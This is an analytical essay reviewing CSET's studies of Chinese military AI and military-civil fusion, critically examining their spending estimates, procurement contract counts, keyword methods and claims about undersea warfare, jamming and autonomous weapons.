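# CSET's studies of Chinese military AI and military-civil fusion, 2019 to 2022

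## China's military-civil fusion policy and CSET's first studies, 2019 to 2020

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organization at Georgetown University, studies how new technologies affect security. It opened in January 2019 and planned to spend its first two years on AI and advanced computing, according to a notice in Hannas and Chang (2019), *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology*. Much of its early work concerned China. Between 2019 and 2022, its analysts published several studies of how the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, was adopting AI. They used policy plans, budget reports, journal articles, university employment figures and, later, military purchase notices, all of which anyone could in principle obtain.

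CSET chose its evidence because of a gap in earlier research. The PLA talks openly about its ambitions for AI but guards information about its capabilities. Most outside analysis had therefore focused on the ambitions, a complaint Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) made in *Harnessed Lightning*, CSET's main study of the subject. There may have been little else to describe in 2017, when Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, judged in *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare* (The Strategy Bridge) that the PLA was still in the early stages of speculation and experiment.

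Chinese defence white papers set out those ambitions as three stages of modernization. Mechanization, a priority from the 1980s, meant giving units modern platforms such as armoured personnel carriers and infantry fighting vehicles. In 2020 the PLA announced that it had "basically achieved" this. Informatization, the main effort since the 1990s, aims to win wars by controlling information, with networks and long-range precision weapons. The PLA plans to complete it by 2027. The PLA calls the third stage, built on AI and autonomous systems, "intelligentization", a term that first appeared in the 2015 white paper.

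The stages overlap a good deal. Fedasiuk and colleagues cite the analyst Dean Cheng, who pointed out that some units fly a variety of drones while others are still exchanging towed guns for self-propelled ones. The last of the three terms, "intelligentized," is also broad. In *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, Bitzinger, Evron and Yang (2021) take it to cover AI, cloud computing, big data analytics, quantum computing and autonomous systems, so a Chinese officer who writes about "intelligentized" equipment may mean any of these.

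### Military-civil fusion on paper

Military-civil fusion (MCF) is the Chinese policy of joining the civilian and defence economies so that each can use the other's technology, people and capital. It matters for AI because commercial firms and universities develop more of the technology than arms manufacturers do. The policy also alarmed US officials. Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, argued in 2019 that foreigners could hardly deal with China's high-tech sector without helping its armed forces.

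The idea behind military-civil fusion predates the term. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping introduced a policy of civil-military integration, under which state arms makers were to produce civilian goods as well. His slogan for it included the phrase "giving priority to military products", but by the end of the 1990s civilian goods accounted for an estimated 80 to 90% of the defence industry's output by value. Bitzinger and colleagues describe missile plants that assembled refrigerators and aircraft companies that built minicars. By the mid-1990s former weapons factories made 70% of China's taxis. Very little commercial technology went into weapons.

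From the mid-1990s the government tried to correct this by promoting technology with both civilian and military uses. Shipbuilding gained most, because naval and merchant ships were often built in the same yards. Other industries gained little. Bitzinger and colleagues cite an estimate that less than 1% of China's commercial high-tech firms did defence work. Hu Jintao, then the Communist Party's general secretary, introduced the term "military-civil fusion" at the party congress of 2007. His successor, Xi Jinping, made the policy a national strategy in 2015 and created a central commission to oversee it in 2017. Under Deng, arms makers were meant to help the civilian economy. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) describe Xi's version as aiming for a single "integrated national strategic system", in which the PLA can draw on civilian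 technology and civilian firms can compete for defence contracts.

A 2017 plan applied the policy to science and technology, and CSET published an English translation in June 2020 as *The 13th Five-Year Special Plan for S&T Military-Civil Fusion Development*. The translators' introduction defines MCF as a "two-way flow", in which the armed forces and the civilian economy supply each other with technology and other resources and both benefit. This definition corrects a common English-language reading of MCF as a one-way seizure of civilian technology by the army. According to the introduction, the plan was meant to reduce the "stovepipes" that keep the military and civilian sectors apart. The plan's opening lines invoke the party's Central Committee, the State Council (China's cabinet) and the Central Military Commission, so the policy had the backing of the party, the government and the armed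 forces. The plan also identifies Beijing's priority fields, including AI.

CSET also translated a more specific plan, the 2016 *National 13th Five-Year Plan for the Development of Strategic Emerging Industries*. It sets numerical targets for the growth of many high-tech industries, and an appendix lists the ministries responsible for each technology. Researchers can use the targets and the list to work out where to look for results.

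The text does not show the policy's results. Someone relying only on Deng's slogan would have wrongly concluded that China's arms factories were concentrating on arms. Similarly, the 2017 plan shows that Beijing wanted to break down barriers between soldiers and civilians, which is good evidence that the barriers existed but no evidence that Beijing removed them. CSET's analysts read the plan with this caution. Emily Weinstein, in testimony to a US congressional commission (2021), used the translation and wrote of what the strategy would produce "when (and if) finalized".

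Policy texts are also difficult to use because governments change their vocabulary, so counting mentions of a policy's name can make it seem to have faded when it hasn't. The University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC, 2022) found that the five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 already played down the MCF strategy. McFaul and colleagues also note that Beijing now uses the term less in public, but they don't commit to an explanation. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2026) is more definite, concluding that Beijing stopped talking about MCF because it had become a major irritant in relations with the United States, but kept pursuing it.

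The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, supports the view that the policy is still active. Beijing issued the outline on 13 March 2026, and the Jamestown Foundation's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* lists MCF among the plan's military priorities. Liao and Arostegui (2026), in *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People's Liberation Army's Procurement Bottlenecks?*, place MCF within a broader goal of "national strategic integration", which ties the country's economic and technological base to defence. They add that a draft law on MCF has circulated since 2018 but that Beijing has not published it.

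### Money, opinions and graduates

CSET's analysts needed evidence that showed China's practice more directly than its plans did, and they started with spending. In 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, estimated that spending on AI systems in China had been $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. Jamieson did not say that the estimate covered only research, or only public money, but commentators compared it with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to invest in AI research. Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, tried to establish how much the Chinese government could have spent on AI research and development in 2018.

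Acharya and Arnold started with the Ministry of Finance's report for that year, which put government spending on science and technology at 832.7 billion yuan ($120.7 billion). Because the report doesn't list AI spending separately, they took two civilian programmes that publicly describe their projects, measured what share of each concerned AI, and applied those shares to the ministry's totals.

For basic research, Acharya and Arnold used data from the National Natural Science Foundation, China's largest funder in that area. A keyword search found 1,268 grants related to AI, which made up 3.1% of the foundation's grant money. In the foundation's own accounts, AI received 1.2%, or 3.2% with automation included. For applied research, they reviewed 40 funding calls from the National Key R&D Programs, containing 594 sub-projects. Of these, 85 counted as AI under a broad definition that included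 robotics and "smart" systems, and 22 under a strict one. They estimated that AI received 3 to 10% of the funding, and that civilian spending on AI totaled $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion.

The military estimate is much rougher, since China does not publish a defence research budget. The ministry's total for science and technology was 308.8 billion yuan larger than the sum of its itemized spending, and earlier scholars had presumed that such undisclosed money was at least partly military. To get a ceiling, Acharya and Arnold supposed that all of it was. They then assumed that 60% went to research and development, and that AI took at most 10% of that:

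308.8 billion × 0.6 × 0.10 ≈ 18.5 billion yuan, or about $2.7 billion

All three factors are uncertain. Acharya and Arnold thought it highly unlikely that all the undisclosed money was military. The 60% comes from an analysis of spending in 2011. They had no evidence of how the PLA divides its research money, so they took a rough range for the AI share from the civilian programmes. They attached "very low certainty" to the result. The real sum could be even smaller than the bottom of their range, about $300 million, because that figure starts from the same 308.8 billion yuan and lowers only the AI share, to 1%.

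The civilian half has its own weakness, which also affects the military half. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a US nonprofit where Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied the same question, pointed out that the two programmes made up only about 10% of China's non-defence research spending. The institute thought it unlikely that anyone could analyse the other 90% in similar detail (quoted in Conservative Daily News, 2020).

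The estimate still helped rule out spending of tens of billions of dollars on military AI research. Under its most generous assumptions, all Chinese defence research in 2018, from engines to submarines, came to about $27 billion, and AI would have had to take up nearly all of it. This reasoning assumes that the ministry recorded military research under science and technology, so it would miss any money recorded elsewhere. It also covers only research, not purchases of finished equipment such as drones.

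Ryan Fedasiuk's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020) examined 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defence industry engineers and academics at leading universities. It used these articles instead of high-level plans, which Fedasiuk argued are "poor indicators of AI development in practice", and official statements, which sceptics can dismiss as empty talk. The paper sorted the articles' arguments by how the writers expected AI to affect military capabilities and strategic stability, roughly the condition in which no nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first.

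The writers were mostly hopeful about AI's military capabilities. They expected it to help detect, track and strike targets, above all through smart munitions, drones and surveillance software. They also worried that an enemy could fool such systems with doctored inputs or break into the networks that carry commands.

They were pessimistic about AI's effect on stability, most often arguing that it could raise the risk of miscalculation or escalation in a conflict and weaken a country's ability to retaliate. They were particularly worried about American systems. They feared that an AI-enabled anti-ship missile, the AGM-158C, could help overwhelm Chinese air defences, that software that automatically finds and exploits security flaws could expose command systems, and that decision-support tools could shorten the time China had to respond to an attack.

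Fedasiuk found that the same writers tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes relying on outdated or inaccurate projections, and compared this to the Cold War "missile gap", when Americans overestimated the Soviet arsenal. The writers were less impressed with their own side's military AI, and said it was held back by too little data, personnel who lacked the necessary technical literacy or security clearances, and a shortage of high-end chips.

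Fedasiuk advised the US government to keep data, skilled people and advanced chips out of the PLA's reach while avoiding an arms race. These goals conflict more than is apparent from the study's summary. The Chinese writers frequently cited the gap with the United States as a reason to invest faster, and restrictions that maintain the gap leave that reason in place.

The articles are good evidence of what Chinese specialists were prepared to publish, but weaker evidence of what commanders believed. Engineers who want funding also have some motive to describe rivals as strong and their own laboratories as short of resources. Later samples suggest that the worries persisted. CSET repeated the study with 59 articles from 2020 to 2022 in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, and a CSET note on that study, *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, reports that many Chinese experts still feared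 rapid and uncontrollable escalation, even to nuclear war. RAND (2026), the American research institute, has also used this approach, drawing on more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-affiliated journals for its own assessment.

American lawmakers feared that Chinese students would train in the United States and then go home to work on weapons. In May 2020, a presidential proclamation restricted visas on grounds of MCF (Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia, 2024). For CSET's remaining study of that year, *Universities and the Chinese Defense Technology Workforce*, Fedasiuk and Weinstein collected 2019 employment data from 45 elite Chinese universities and Ministry of Education lists of joint training projects between universities and companies.

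They found that China's defence state-owned enterprises, which make most of its military equipment, had directly hired about 6,000 graduates from 29 of the universities. The companies hired far more people with advanced degrees than with bachelor's degrees. Three quarters of the recruits came from the "Seven Sons of National Defense", seven universities run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The vast majority of civilian universities also appeared to have at least some connection to the defence industry, so a blacklist of only the Seven Sons would cover most of this recruitment but miss many smaller ties.

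The training records show that 13 American technology companies set up projects with the Seven Sons in 2018 and 2019, mainly to train teachers and develop courses in machine learning, big data and chip design. The partners included the Chinese subsidiaries or joint ventures of Google, Intel, Microsoft and IBM. Fedasiuk and Weinstein concluded that such companies "may inadvertently aid" China's military modernization. The word "may" is warranted because a machine learning course can prepare students for work in banking as well as missile engineering. The hiring figures need similar care, because defence state-owned enterprises also make civilian goods and a job at one does not necessarily involve weapons. Placement data from Chinese universities also cannot settle the lawmakers' original worry, since they do not show how many people trained in America returned to defence work.

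By the end of 2020, CSET could put a loose upper limit on military AI research, describe what Chinese specialists hoped and feared, and trace part of the industry's recruitment. It could not identify any AI system that a particular PLA unit had ordered, or give the price or the seller. That information sometimes appears in purchase notices, but not in writings or budgets. The PLA and its state suppliers published tens of thousands of these notices in 2020, and Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy later drew 343 AI-related contracts from them.

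## How Harnessed Lightning counted AI contracts and estimated spending

The 343 contracts came from 66,207 procurement records that PLA units and defence state-owned enterprises published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. A procurement record can come from any stage of a purchase. Early on, a unit may announce a requirement, ask for prices or invite bids, which shows what it wants. An award notice comes at the end and names the winner, so it is evidence of supply, though it doesn't prove that the goods arrived or worked. Fedasiuk and colleagues based their count on the 21,086 award notices. In 3,847 of these, the buyer had gone to a single supplier without competition.

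The buyers had marked 14,024 of the records confidential and 2,270 secret, and the dataset contains little more than a title for each of these. Fedasiuk and colleagues excluded the marked awards from their AI count, which removed roughly one award in eight and left 18,354 public equipment contracts. These ranged from toilet seats and ball bearings to complete CH-4 combat drones.

Defence companies awarded most of these contracts. The five service branches (the Ground Force, Navy, Air Force, Rocket Force and Strategic Support Force, which then handled space, cyber and information warfare) awarded 3,726. The other 14,628 came from defence companies, theatre commands and military research institutes. A "PLA contract" in this dataset may therefore be a missile manufacturer buying parts from a subcontractor, which matters for the spending estimate below.

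Fedasiuk and colleagues put the number of public records at 49,913 in a table, 49,493 in the text and 45,868 in an appendix. Only the first figure, added to the confidential and secret records, gives the total of 66,207. The same table implies 18,573 public awards, 219 more than the 18,354 they use everywhere else. They don't explain the differences. Using the higher award count would lower the AI share only from 1.87% to 1.85%. But anyone who wants to reproduce the count from the raw award data, which CSET has put on GitHub, will have to decide which records to start from.

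### Fourteen keywords and 180 rejections

Fedasiuk and colleagues searched the contract titles for 14 keywords. Some were narrow, such as "artificial intelligence", "computer vision" and the English abbreviation "AI". Others were very broad, including the Chinese words for "intelligent", "automatic", "unmanned", "prediction" and "learning". The researchers started with explicit phrases and widened the list to avoid missing relevant contracts. At least one keyword appeared in 523 titles.

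A list that broad also picks up a lot of irrelevant material. The word for "learning", for example, brings up military education as well as machine learning. The authors checked the names and descriptions of all 523 contracts by hand and removed 180. They rejected moulds for manufacturing drones, wing parts, "intelligent welding systems", "automatic drilling equipment", semi-automated blasting equipment and a study of prediction methods for low-emission gas turbines. They kept complete off-the-shelf drones, a simulation system for cruise missiles and drones, automatic weather monitoring, intelligent power distribution, and research on algorithms that use seismic waves to work out how deep a projectile has penetrated. This left 343 contracts, or 1.9% of the 18,354.

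It is hard to think of a rule that would include intelligent power distribution but exclude intelligent welding, as *Harnessed Lightning* does. The notices rarely describe how a product works, and the authors acknowledge that it is unclear what makes most of the vehicles "intelligent". They used a broad definition of AI because the Pentagon's own definition is wide enough to include decades-old autopilots, and because Chinese defence engineers often blur the line between unmanned and autonomous systems. If AI means machine learning, the true number is probably smaller than 343, perhaps much smaller.

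The authors sorted the contracts into seven military uses and an "other" category, then checked their labels with Elicit, a research assistant that the laboratory Ought had built on OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3. They gave Elicit some of their labels as examples and had it label the remaining contracts. It agreed with them in 50% of cases. One author then reviewed the disagreements, changed some of the labels and ran Elicit again, and agreement rose to 62%. The authors kept their own label wherever a disagreement remained. The newsletter ChinAI, excerpted in CSET's *IBM Watson Leaves China in Defeat* (2021), found the 50% figure funny but took the exercise as a sign of how hard the authors had tried to double-check their results.

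The exercise shows care, but 62% agreement is not very reassuring. Vehicles were the largest category, with 121 of the 343 contracts, so a tool that labelled every contract a vehicle would have matched the authors' labels 35% of the time. The improvement from 50 to 62% also came after an author had changed labels in response to the first run, so it isn't independent confirmation. GPT-3 may have been wrong in many of the cases where the labels differed. Either way, the comparison only covered what the contracts were for, so it could not settle whether a drone or an alarm should have counted as AI.

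The authors also used Elicit to look for AI contracts that the keywords had missed. They trained it on the 523 labelled contracts, without giving it the keywords, and had it review 1,000 rows of the original dataset. It flagged a few extra contracts, but none concerned AI. This check is useful but has limited power. Even if the 1,000 rows were a random sample and Elicit missed nothing, the keywords could still have missed up to about 0.3% of the contracts (at the usual 95% confidence level), or about 50 of some 18,000.

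### From a share of contracts to $1.6 billion

Fedasiuk and colleagues used the share of contracts to estimate what the PLA spends on AI. They began with the official defence budget for 2021, $209 billion. In 2017, the last year for which China gave a detailed breakdown, 41% of the budget had gone on equipment. They assumed that this proportion still held, and that AI received the same share of equipment money as it did of public contracts:

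0.41 × $209 billion ≈ $86 billion for equipment

0.019 × $86 billion ≈ $1.6 billion for AI

The calculation applies a proportion from 2017 and contracts from 2020 to a budget from 2021, but these mismatches probably don't matter much. The bigger problem is that the second line treats a share of contracts as a share of money, which is correct only if AI contracts cost as much, on average, as all the others. Fedasiuk and colleagues don't report an average price for the others, so readers can't check this from their figures.

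They do report prices for the AI contracts, or at least for the 205 whose notices gave one. The cheapest was an "intelligent" sound-and-light alarm for $1,300, and the most expensive was a $3 million platform for managing drone data. The average was about $240,000 and the total $49 million. (An endnote converts this total to 3.5 billion yuan, which is a slip. At roughly seven yuan to the dollar, $49 million is about 350 million yuan, and 205 contracts at the reported average of 1.7 million yuan come to the same amount.)

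A rough annual total for the visible contracts follows from these prices, although Fedasiuk and colleagues don't calculate one. It requires supposing that the unpriced contracts cost as much as the priced ones, and that the rest of the year resembled the eight months in the dataset:

$49 million × (343 ÷ 205) × (12 ÷ 8) ≈ $120 million

The published estimate of $1.6 billion is about 13 times larger than the total value of the AI contracts, so more than 90% of it doesn't appear in those contracts.

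Harnessed Lightning acknowledges that the contracts are "noticeably small" and explains that the most expensive AI projects are probably secret, while much of the other money goes to research and development rather than finished products. The United States calls a defence acquisition programme "major" if its lifetime procurement costs are expected to exceed $2.79 billion, and nothing in the Chinese dataset comes close to that. Some organizations are also missing from the dataset entirely. Base 311, the PLA unit mainly responsible for psychological operations, has published work on using AI to automate propaganda but appears in none of the public notices. For these reasons, Fedasiuk and colleagues describe $1.6 billion as a floor and think the true figure is probably higher.

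Harnessed Lightning is right that the public notices leave out a great deal, which makes the $49 million they show a minimum for real spending, on the paper's broad definition of AI. The $1.6 billion estimate already includes the unseen money, and assumes that 1.9% of it goes to AI. That share could be too high. Ships, aircraft and missiles are very expensive, and if they take up most of the equipment budget, small software and drone contracts could easily make up 1.9% of purchases by number but a far smaller share of the money. It could also be too low, if the secret programmes are unusually rich in AI. Public contracts don't show which is the case, so the $1.6 billion is better read as a rough central guess than as a minimum.

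The estimate also depends heavily on whose contracts are counted. The service branches awarded 188 of the 343 AI contracts, which made up 5% of their purchases, compared with about 1% for all other buyers combined. The branches' share is arguably the right one to use, since the $86 billion is the PLA's money and the PLA presumably pays for a manufacturer's parts when it buys the finished weapon. The same method would then give $4.3 billion. That figure is no more reliable than $1.6 billion, because it also counts every contract equally regardless of value. But since one defensible change nearly triples the estimate, the method shouldn't carry much weight in comparisons between countries.

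### "On par" with the Pentagon

Fedasiuk and colleagues nonetheless suggested that the PLA might spend between $1.6 billion and $2.7 billion a year on AI, and that this was likely on par with the US armed forces. They derived the lower figure from equipment purchases, but the upper figure is Acharya and Arnold's 2019 ceiling on military AI research. If both figures were correct, they should be added together, and the total could be well above $2.7 billion.

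For U.S. spending, *Harnessed Lightning* relied on two analyses of Pentagon budgets, one by Chad Peltier for *War on the Rocks* and the other by Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020), in *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*. From these it took a range of $800 million to $1.3 billion for AI in 2020, and another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems.

China looks ahead or behind depending on whether the American total includes spending on autonomy. Even the low Chinese estimate is higher than American spending on AI alone. But the Chinese count includes autonomy, because "unmanned" and "autonomous" were among the keywords and more than a third of the contracts were for vehicles. Harnessed Lightning acknowledges this in an endnote. A like-for-like comparison has to add American spending on AI and autonomy, which gives $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion. This range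 barely overlaps with the Chinese one, and its midpoint is about 70% higher.

Other considerations favour China. *Harnessed Lightning* points out that a dollar's worth of yuan buys more in China than a dollar does in the United States, although it also cites a warning that general price comparisons don't reflect the cost of military goods. Secret programmes would add to the Chinese total, but the Pentagon also has secret programmes that an analysis of published budgets would miss. One can say little more than that both countries probably spent in the low billions of dollars, and even that relies on a doubtful estimate of spending from contracts.

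News reports mostly repeated the conclusion without its qualifications. In *China invests in artificial intelligence to counter US Joint Warfighting Concept*, an opinion article for a defence news site, Fedasiuk (2021) wrote that the two countries were investing "about the same amount". *China matching Pentagon spending*, an article in National Defense magazine, attributed the claim of parity to "experts". The Record's *China's PLA has made 'extraordinary progress' in procuring AI for combat* also reported equal spending, but usefully compared the estimate with the $70 billion figure that had circulated in Washington since General Jamieson's 2018 speech. It wrongly reported that state-owned companies approve most of the AI purchases, although the service branches had awarded more than half of the contracts.

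The South China Morning Post's *Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research* made the strongest claim, that Chinese spending "may be higher than America's". The article gave both of the American ranges, which together exceed the Chinese one, but didn't add them up. It also reported that only 22 of 273 suppliers were free of US restrictions, when those 22 were the only ones that faced them. CSET then posted a notice of the coverage on its website, which said that China "could be investing more" in military AI than the United States, although *Harnessed Lightning* had argued only that their spending was roughly equal.

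### The larger count of 2025

McFaul and colleagues returned to award notices four years later with a much larger collection, covering January 2023 to December 2024, and used language models for much of the sorting. They searched for possible AI contracts with a list of more than 300 Chinese terms, then classified each notice in two ways. They checked the project title against another set of keywords, some marking a notice as AI-related and others as unrelated, and they used OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini to judge the notice against a written definition. They accepted the result if the two methods agreed. Otherwise, a person read the notice and decided.

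This arrangement saves human effort for the difficult cases, but when the keywords and the model made the same error, usually no one would have reviewed it. Such errors could happen fairly often, because the title words that counted in favour of AI included "data", "software", "server" and "analysis". However, the rules are explicit enough for someone else to apply, which is an improvement on the personal judgement used to separate welding from power distribution in 2021.

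| | Fedasiuk and colleagues | McFaul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 30 March to 1 December 2020 | January 2023 to December 2024 |
| AI-related awards | 343 | 2,857 |
| Awards with a price | 205 (60%) | 2,090 (73%) |
| Total of those prices | $49 million | $535.5 million |
| Average price | about $240,000 | about $256,000 |

McFaul and colleagues did not try to estimate all Chinese military spending on AI from their $535.5 million figure. They warned that their dataset almost certainly understates what the defence sector buys because it lacks classified documents, and said they couldn't claim it was representative.

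McFaul and colleagues counted 1,249 awards between May and December 2024, which is 3.6 times the 343 in Harnessed Lightning's 2020 data, which covered a period of about the same length. However, the two studies used different search terms and definitions. Harnessed Lightning searched for the bare words "intelligent" and "automatic", while the 2025 study mostly required longer phrases, such as "intelligent perception". The 2025 definition includes data collection and labelling, along with hardware that might merely support AI, but excludes medical systems. The 2025 study also counted title words such as "equipment", "maintenance" and "electricity" against a notice, so it might well have excluded some of the power distribution and predictive maintenance contracts that Fedasiuk and colleagues accepted. Neither team has published a count that applies both sets of rules to the same records, so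 nobody knows how much of the increase comes from the change of method.

The buyers also differ. Defence companies and other organizations outside the service branches awarded 45% of the AI contracts in 2020, whereas in the later data the buyer was usually the PLA itself. The PLA may also have changed how much it publishes. Comparing shares would avoid some of these problems, but McFaul and colleagues say only that their notices were a small fraction of all Chinese military procurement documents, so there is no later figure to compare with the 1.9%.

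Growth within the 2025 data is easier to interpret, because the same rules apply throughout. Some records are missing for January to April 2023, so McFaul and colleagues compared May to December of each year. The number of AI-related awards rose from 1,039 to 1,249:

(1,249 − 1,039) ÷ 1,039 ≈ 20%

McFaul and colleagues give the increase as 16%, probably because they divided by the later number instead of the earlier one. They also describe the eight-month period as seven months. The value of the awards grew more slowly, by 12.5%, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. They conclude that the PLA significantly expanded its buying of AI. That is the most likely explanation and fits Beijing's stated plans, but the PLA could also have bought at a steady rate and published more of its notices.

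## What the Chinese military bought and asked for

Nearly a fifth of the 343 AI-related contracts from 2020 were for intelligence work, the second-largest group after vehicles. Fedasiuk and colleagues classed 41 contracts that fit none of their seven uses as "other".

| Use | Contracts | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 121 (35%) | Ground Force: "drone swarm targets", about $900,000 |
| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | 63 (18%) | Strategic Support Force: software for processing text in several languages |
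| Maintenance and logistics | 38 (11%) | Ground Force: a networked "intelligent packaging system" for bullets, $275,000 |
| Information and electronic warfare | 29 (8%) | Ground Force: a "microwave reconnaissance jamming drone", $160,000 |
| Simulation and training | 22 (6%) | Strategic Support Force: a drone simulation and training centre, $630,000 |
| Command and control | 15 (4%) | Ground Force: decision-making software for battalions and companies |
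| Target recognition | 14 (4%) | Naval Aviation University: deep learning to detect targets at sea |
| Other | 41 (12%) | Work on an "intelligent co-processor accelerator card" |

The order for drone swarm targets shows how little the notices reveal. It may have been for a group of cheap drones for gunners to practice shooting at, and Fedasiuk and colleagues admit that they can't tell what an engagement with such a swarm would look like. Their appendix describes what seems to be the same order, at $890,000, as the development of a swarm. The autonomous vehicle category also includes some munitions, which is why the research on how deep projectiles penetrate is listed there.

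The Ground Force bought its decision-making software from 4Paradigm, one of China's largest suppliers of AI to businesses. Chinese strategists write a great deal about using AI in command, but only 15 contracts were for this purpose. Most had vague titles such as "intelligent control equipment", and the few with enough detail to judge seemed meant to assist officers' decisions rather than automate them. Fedasiuk and colleagues think the most important command projects are secret, which is plausible but impossible to check from public notices.

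The authors often filled in missing details from suppliers' websites, which show what a company sells but not which product a unit bought. For instance, the Strategic Support Force's Information Engineering University ordered an "internet public opinion AI clustering system" from an electronics wholesaler in Zhengzhou. The authors offer this as an example of the military exploring AI for disinformation. The related products on the wholesaler's site cost between $6,000 and $56,000 and track people's browsing and search history. They sound more like tools for monitoring users of an office network than for influencing opinion abroad.

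The study also describes systems that don't come from the purchase records. StarSee, a Chinese military AI company, advertises a "Real-time Combat Intelligence Guidance System" for identifying foreign weapons and estimating the threat they pose. In a demonstration, the system appeared to track Chinese aircraft near an American destroyer off California. Another company, DataExa, advertises a database on American aircraft carrier groups. Both companies claim the Chinese military as a client or partner, but Fedasiuk and colleagues could not confirm from the records that the military had bought these products. A third company, Anwise Global, won PLA contracts, but it is unclear whether any covered SIMBAT, its program for evaluating the effectiveness of weapons.

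The five service branches made 20% of the public purchases but 55% of the AI-related ones. This may be partly because arms manufacturers buy large quantities of ordinary components, which increase their totals. Even so, the largest buyer of AI-related equipment was a manufacturer, the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), whose subsidiaries awarded 82 contracts.

| Service branch | AI share of public awards | AI-related awards |
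|---|---|---|
| Ground Force | 8.5% | 58 of 682 |
| Rocket Force | 5.8% | 4 of 69 |
| Air Force | 5.0% | 10 of 199 |
| Navy | 4.6% | 51 of 1,102 |
| Strategic Support Force | 3.9% | 65 of 1,674 |

The Air Force published few contracts of any kind, but AI made up a slightly larger share of them than of the Navy's. The Air Force's ten AI contracts therefore don't support Fedasiuk and colleagues' inference that it was much less interested in AI than the Navy. They infer the same about the Air Force and the Ground Force, whose share was indeed high, at more than twice the Strategic Support Force's. The Ground Force bought relatively more for maintenance and logistics, while the Strategic Support Force bought relatively more for information and electronic warfare.

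### Undersea warfare and jamming

Fedasiuk and colleagues think the PLA wants to use AI to erode the American advantage in undersea warfare, and to jam the networks that link American sensors and weapons. They reached these conclusions by comparing the contracts with military writings, research papers and news reports, and the contracts provide rather little of the evidence.

Only five of the 343 contracts were for autonomous underwater vehicles, and most of the vehicle contracts were for aircraft. Other purchases had some bearing on undersea warfare, including target recognition research at Harbin Engineering University, which builds underwater vehicles. The Navy also bought ocean mapping from Startest Marine, whose catalogue includes a sonar vehicle. Fedasiuk and colleagues suggest that such a vehicle could help find American submarines, but the Navy's contract was for mapping. They also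 cite a Chinese vehicle that dived below 10,000 metres in 2020. A civilian institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences built it, so the dive is evidence of Chinese engineering rather than of the Navy's purchases.

Better evidence for the undersea conclusion came later, in *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals (RFPs), or invitations to bid, that PLA units issued in 2023 and 2024. Many of these concerned finding things under water. Units asked for AI that could recognize targets from sonar data, improve the homing of torpedoes and model normal ocean noise so that a submarine would stand out against it. They also wanted predictions of water temperature, which affects how sonar performs. Some of this work would be equally useful for fisheries or weather forecasting, and the study assumes a military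 or security purpose because the PLA was the buyer, but the sonar and torpedo requests are hard to explain without such a purpose.

The conclusion about jamming is wrong, which is a more serious problem. *Harnessed Lightning* ends by claiming that "a plurality" of the PLA's equipment contracts concerned information operations and control of the electromagnetic spectrum. Fedasiuk and colleagues counted only 29 such contracts, or 8%, against 121 for vehicles. Adding all 63 intelligence contracts would bring the total to only 92.

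The 29 contracts are also mixed, covering public opinion and cybersecurity as well as electronic warfare. The study lists seven electronic warfare contracts from identifiable PLA units, and only one of them, for the microwave drone, mentions jamming. The others include a system for managing software configurations at a space launch centre, a terminal for collecting environmental noise, and equipment that automatically switches between optical fibre lines. Such switches normally keep one's own communications running when a line fails. Fedasiuk nevertheless wrote in an opinion article that "dozens" of the contracts were for cognitive electronic warfare, in which software learns to recognize and counter enemy signals. For that to be true, nearly all 29 would have to be for this purpose. Fedasiuk also wrote that none of the contracts focused on building resilient networks, which is hard to reconcile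 with the fibre switches.

The PLA very probably wants to use AI for jamming, but Chinese military writings are much stronger evidence of this than the 2020 contracts, which add little to them. A textbook from the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) describes American forces as extremely dependent on their information networks and argues that breaking these networks could paralyse the whole system. PLA theorists call this approach "systems destruction". Probasco and colleagues found later requests that also fit it, in which units asked for AI tools to detect and interfere with satellite communications, and for a library of jamming algorithms.

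### Autonomous weapons

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks its targets without a person approving each attack. The Chinese government has called for a ban on such weapons but defines them so narrowly that it could build many systems others would call autonomous. Opinion within the PLA is divided. In 2021, after reports that a Turkish drone had attacked a person in Libya on its own, three PLA researchers wrote that fully autonomous weapons lacked "moral responsibility" and seriously challenged international humanitarian law. Other officers expect combat to become too fast for unaided humans.

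Fedasiuk and colleagues contrast these objections with the work of Chinese laboratories. According to a state newspaper, the lifelong pursuit of NUDT's target recognition laboratory is to give missiles a "super-powerful brain." Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that deep learning could make missiles more accurate against targets at sea and on land. Because an autonomous weapon needs software to recognize targets and control fire, Fedasiuk and colleagues conclude that the PLA "may yet develop" weapons that can find and attack people on their own.

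That conclusion is cautious enough, but they also say that NUDT's laboratory and the Shenyang Institute of Automation appear to be driving the development of autonomous weapons in China. The evidence doesn't support that claim. A missile can use target recognition software after an officer has chosen the target and ordered the launch, and a surveillance drone can use it without carrying a weapon. Showing that the PLA had deployed an autonomous weapon would require evidence that a particular system can fire without human approval and that units have received it. None of the 14 target recognition contracts provides that evidence, and some went to universities and institutes still in the early stages of research. The published research reported accuracy above 80%, but many of the algorithms had learned to find stationary targets in overhead images, which is far easier than picking out a moving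 soldier under fire.

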